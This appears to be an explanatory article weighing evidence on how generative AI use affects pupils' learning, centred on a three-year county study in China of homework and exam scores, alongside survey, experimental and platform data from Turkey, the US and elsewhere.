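For *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), Strömberg (Stockholm University) and Lei and Wu (both University of Hong Kong) followed pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China from September 2022 to June 2025. Their sample covers five junior high and four senior high schools, which together enrol 90% of the county's secondary pupils. The county has more than a million people and economic output of just under $6,000 per person.

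The local education bureau supplied exam results, homework marks and the times when pupils opened and submitted each assignment online. In June 2025 it also sent pupils a survey through class chat groups, asking when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told pupils to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody verified that they did.

Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in marks, because AI users and non-users may have differed from the start. For pupils who began using AI in a given month, they measured how much marks had changed since the month before, then subtracted the change over the same period among pupils who never used AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if the two groups' marks would have changed by the same amount without AI.

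The results were these.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of using AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores | Up 18% after 6 to 10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | Down from 64 minutes to about 45 |
| Monthly closed-book exams | Down 20% after 6 to 10 months |
| Zhongkao | Down 7% for all users; down 24% after two or more years of use |
| Gaokao | Down 7% for all users; down 18% after two or more years of use |

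The larger entrance-exam figures have been quoted more widely than the averages. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a blog post by Gabriel Demombynes, gives the falls of 18% and 24% but doesn't mention that they apply only to pupils with at least two years of use. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the slow build-up of the effect to what the exams cover, since a pupil who began using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of the material for that June's zhongkao without it.

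The pupils who had used AI for two years are also unusual, because they must have started by June 2023, before ByteDance launched Doubao and when few pupils in the county used AI. The average fall of 7% is a more reliable guide to what had happened to pupils by 2025, though the fall could grow as they use AI for longer.

### What 20 per cent means

Strömberg and colleagues set the average score of pupils not yet using AI at 100 and express every result relative to it, so a 20% fall takes an average pupil from 100 to 80. If that average were 70 marks in an exam, the pupil would lose 14 marks. Readers used to other education trials could easily misread "20%" as 0.20 standard deviations. Zhang (2026) describes the fall correctly in the South China Morning Post report *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*.

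The standard deviation of pupils' monthly average scores is 14.7 points, so a fall of 20 points is about 1.4 standard deviations, seven times the fall of 0.20 standard deviations in the other reading. In a class of 50, a fall of 0.20 would take a pupil in the middle to about 29th place, while a fall of 1.4 would take her to about 46th, if her classmates' marks stayed the same. Most of them use AI too, so their marks would also fall and her rank would change less.

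The figure is so large partly because it uses pupils' averages across seven to nine subjects. A pupil who is weak in maths may be good at history, so averages vary less between pupils than marks in any one subject. In maths alone the fall was 22% of the average score, or 0.84 standard deviations, which would take the middle pupil to about 40th place. That is still more than eight times the median effect of 0.10 in the review of 747 education trials. Demombynes calls the 1.4 "extraordinarily large" and compares it with a gain of 0.31 in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

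### Copying and studying

Strömberg and colleagues blame the losses mainly on pupils who have a chatbot do their homework. They counted a pupil as doing this if she finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, which was faster than any non-user. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met this test. Their homework marks roughly matched the chatbots' known accuracy on similar questions, and their exam marks were very low.

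Pupils who used AI and spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent as long. They got higher homework marks, so they were probably using AI for their homework. Their exam scores before they started using AI were close to average, so the result doesn't seem to come from stronger pupils choosing to work longer.

Time online is a rough measure of effort, since a pupil can leave an assignment open while she eats dinner. Still, the pattern is consistent with pupils learning less when the chatbot does the work and about as much as before when they do it themselves. The data don't show that careful users learned more than non-users, though Peng believes AI has helped him learn more.

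The losses varied a good deal between pupils and subjects:

- Pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.
- Junior high pupils lost 24% and senior high pupils 17%. Teachers told the researchers that senior high pupils did more of their work under supervision.
- The third of pupils with the best marks at the start lost 24%, and the weakest third lost 16%.
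- Boys lost slightly more than girls, mostly because they used AI for longer.
- The fall averaged 27% in social sciences, especially politics and geography, but was only 9% in Chinese.

Few people in the county may have noticed the fall in scores. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI use had lowered the average exam score of all pupils by only 3.4% by June 2024, and by 9.9% a year later, because most pupils started using it late. A teacher who sees one subject would see an AI user's homework improve and would not find a 20% fall in scores especially strange, since about 4% of non-users' monthly records show a fall that large in a single subject.

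### How far to trust the county study

Stan writes that the county study does not show that AI caused the drop in exam marks. That is too dismissive, because the study was designed to test causation and deals with several obvious objections.

In this county, pupils who chose to use AI had similar backgrounds to those who did not, and the two groups' exam marks differed by only about 0.2% before the users started. Boys, pupils with the best marks and children of parents in knowledge-intensive jobs were only slightly more likely to use AI.

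Strömberg and colleagues found no decline in pupils' marks before they started using AI, which suggests that falling marks did not lead them to use it. Users' marks also fell by 23% on county-wide papers, which were the same for every school, so the drop probably didn't come from teachers changing their exams as more of the class used AI.

The method cannot rule out that some event both made a pupil start using AI and harmed her learning in the same month. Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving to work in another region. Strömberg and colleagues reply that the averages of only five pupils who weren't using AI fell by more than 20% within six months, so such shocks can't explain most of the effect. Demombynes agrees that they probably played a very minor part.

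The timing of the earliest losses is a more serious problem. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that pupils who said they had started using generative AI in autumn 2022 had lost about 25% by early 2023, one of the largest falls in the study. OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November 2022, and it was not officially available in mainland China, so it is hard to see which chatbot could have done these pupils' homework in nine subjects so soon. If they misremembered and had started a year later, their marks should not have fallen by early 2023. They may have used other homework software, or something else may have lowered their marks. The group is small, but the explanation for its losses should be the easiest to check.

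The study also found hardly any non-users who finished their homework in less than 50 minutes, which looks too tidy. The survey came from the pupils' teachers, so some pupils must have hidden their AI use, and they would appear in the data as non-users who finished suspiciously fast. It also records about three-quarters of families as having a monthly income below 1,000 yuan (roughly $140), which is oddly low for a county with an annual output of nearly $6,000 a head. This weakens the claim that users and non-users had similar incomes.

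The loss is also surprisingly large given how little study time pupils saved. The researchers estimate that pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5% to 6% of all study time. They suggest that homework matters more than the time spent on it would indicate, because practising recall is an especially effective way to learn, and that pupils who copy homework probably copy other work too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study could not measure either directly.

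Copying homework from a chatbot probably harms learning, and the study adds to the evidence for that. The 20% figure needs confirmation from another county, preferably with app records instead of pupils' memories.

### The survey of more than 320,000 pupils

In a national survey of more than 320,000 pupils, those who used AI at least three times a week also scored lower than lighter users on memory, comprehension, analysis and creativity, according to Stan's summary of the Reuters investigation. The survey is much weaker evidence that AI use causes lower scores. Stan does not report how the researchers measured these abilities or how large the gaps were.

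The word "scored" could refer to self-ratings or test results. If pupils rated themselves, the survey may show only that frequent users feel less confident.

Even perfect tests would not show that AI caused the gap, because struggling pupils may use chatbots more. Suppose 100 weaker pupils each score 60 on a test, 100 stronger pupils each score 80, and AI has no effect on any of them. If 60 of the weaker pupils and 30 of the stronger ones are frequent users, the frequent users would still score about six points lower on average, at 67 compared with 73 for the rest.

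The huge sample makes the estimate of the gap very precise, but the gap could still come entirely from differences between pupils who choose to use AI and those who don't. Following the same pupils over time, as Strömberg and colleagues did, would be much more useful than questioning another 320,000 once.

### Experiments with chatbots that answer and chatbots that hint

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of pupils choosing whether to use AI, because the researchers decide who gets it. Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School and colleagues ran the most relevant one, with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with a chatbot that gave direct answers did better on the practice problems. Strömberg and colleagues report that these pupils then did 17% worse on a closed-book test in the same 90-minute session.

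Another group in the experiment used an AI tutor with limits that teachers had helped to set, so it guided pupils instead of giving them the solution. The limits reduced the harm, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Both groups had AI, so the contrast suggests that the effect on learning depends on whether pupils still have to work out the answer. A tutor can prevent harm without improving learning, though, and the hints in the two physics trials by Dai and colleagues helped some pupils but made others less independent.

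The 17% in Turkey and the 20% in China measure different things. The Turkish figure is the immediate effect of one practice session on one maths test, while the Chinese figure is the effect of at least six months of use across all subjects. The county study found only a small effect in the first month. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils there needed time to learn how to get their homework done with general-purpose apps, while the Turkish chatbot already had the questions. The Turkish experiment therefore supports the claim that getting answers from a chatbot reduces learning, but it doesn't confirm the size of the loss in China.

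Ordinary chatbots can sometimes help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates at an American college study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI did better on a test they took without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The researchers randomised access to AI but not how students used it, so more motivated students may have chosen to use it as a tutor.

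The undergraduates also worked on a single task, under supervision and for a limited time. With AI, they spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. A 14-year-old with homework due in several subjects the next day has a stronger reason to spend the time saved on something else.

Records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, suggest that many pupils outside China do that. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared word problems, which a pupil can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which she must answer by drawing on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT's release, the time high-school pupils spent on word problems fell by 31.3% relative to graph problems. The fall was 9.0% among middle-school pupils, and there was no detectable change among fifth-graders.

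Among college students, the time gap between the two kinds of problem disappeared under supervision, so students had not just become quicker at word problems. FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports that students' success rate on supervised word problems fell to about 60%, from what must have been about two-thirds, while their results on graph problems did not decline. If the pandemic or distraction by phones had caused the fall, results on both kinds of problem should have dropped. The researchers could not see whether students used AI, but their comparison avoids the weak point of the county study, which relies on people's memory of when they started using it.

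The loss on ALEKS is much smaller than the one in China. The pattern by age also differs, as homework time on ALEKS fell more among older pupils, while exam marks in the Chinese county fell more among younger ones. Older pupils may find it easier to save time with a chatbot, and younger ones may lose more for each hour they save, but neither study tested this.

A 2025 paper by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University pooled 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning performance. The journal has since retracted it because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado. The county study still cites the paper. The retraction doesn't show that chatbots harm learning, but anyone who relied on the paper's average would have to look at the individual experiments instead.

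### Whether AI lessons change how pupils use chatbots

The case for AI lessons would be much stronger if they taught pupils to use chatbots while still doing the work that makes them learn. The county study can't show whether the lessons do this, because its data end in June 2025, about a month after the Use Guide came out and before Beijing's compulsory lessons began. The pupils in the study had mostly worked out how to use chatbots by themselves.

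Lessons could help if pupils copy because they don't realise they learn less that way. The Turkish pupils who did worse after using the chatbot did not think they had learned less. The harm would be even harder to notice for pupils in the Chinese county, whose exam marks fell gradually while their homework marks rose. Pupils also tend to think that struggling with a problem means they are learning badly, when it is often a sign that they are learning well.

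A teacher could use two lessons to show a class how chatbots affect learning. In the first, each pupil would solve five equations of one type with a chatbot that gives answers and five of another type with a chatbot that gives only hints. Half the class would swap the two types, in case one is harder. The next day, pupils would solve ten similar equations on paper without help, and the class would compare its total scores on the equations practised with each chatbot. Pupils would also learn about experiments, and a result from their own class might persuade them more than a rule about academic integrity.

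Lessons would help much less if pupils already know that copying is bad for them and do it anyway. Free tools that act as tutors already exist in China, but Strömberg and colleagues found that most pupils in the county preferred general chatbots that give quick answers. The pupils with the best marks lost the most, and it isn't obvious that they are the ones who most need the problem explained.

Strömberg and colleagues suggest telling pupils about the long-term harm of copying, giving more weight to closed-book exams, and having parents and teachers monitor how long pupils work rather than their homework marks. They tested none of these measures. They found that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, and suggest that pupils or teachers may be adapting. This is weak evidence that anyone has learned to use chatbots better, given the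 doubts about the earliest users.

A trial of AI lessons could measure their effect on homework directly. Officials in a province such as Gansu could choose by lot which schools start first, then compare AI literacy, homework times and closed-book marks in both groups. If pupils who had the lessons knew more about AI but still finished their homework in half an hour, the lessons would have raised AI literacy without protecting learning. The times would be useful only while pupils didn't know anyone was checking them, since a pupil can easily paste in the answers and wait 20 minutes before submitting.

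Schools don't have to wait for such a trial before changing where pupils do their homework. In supervised evening study, a teacher who collects phones at the door can enforce the Use Guide in a way that nobody can at home. Pupils like Peng would lose some useful help, but a school could let them put questions to an approved tutor after trying each problem on paper.
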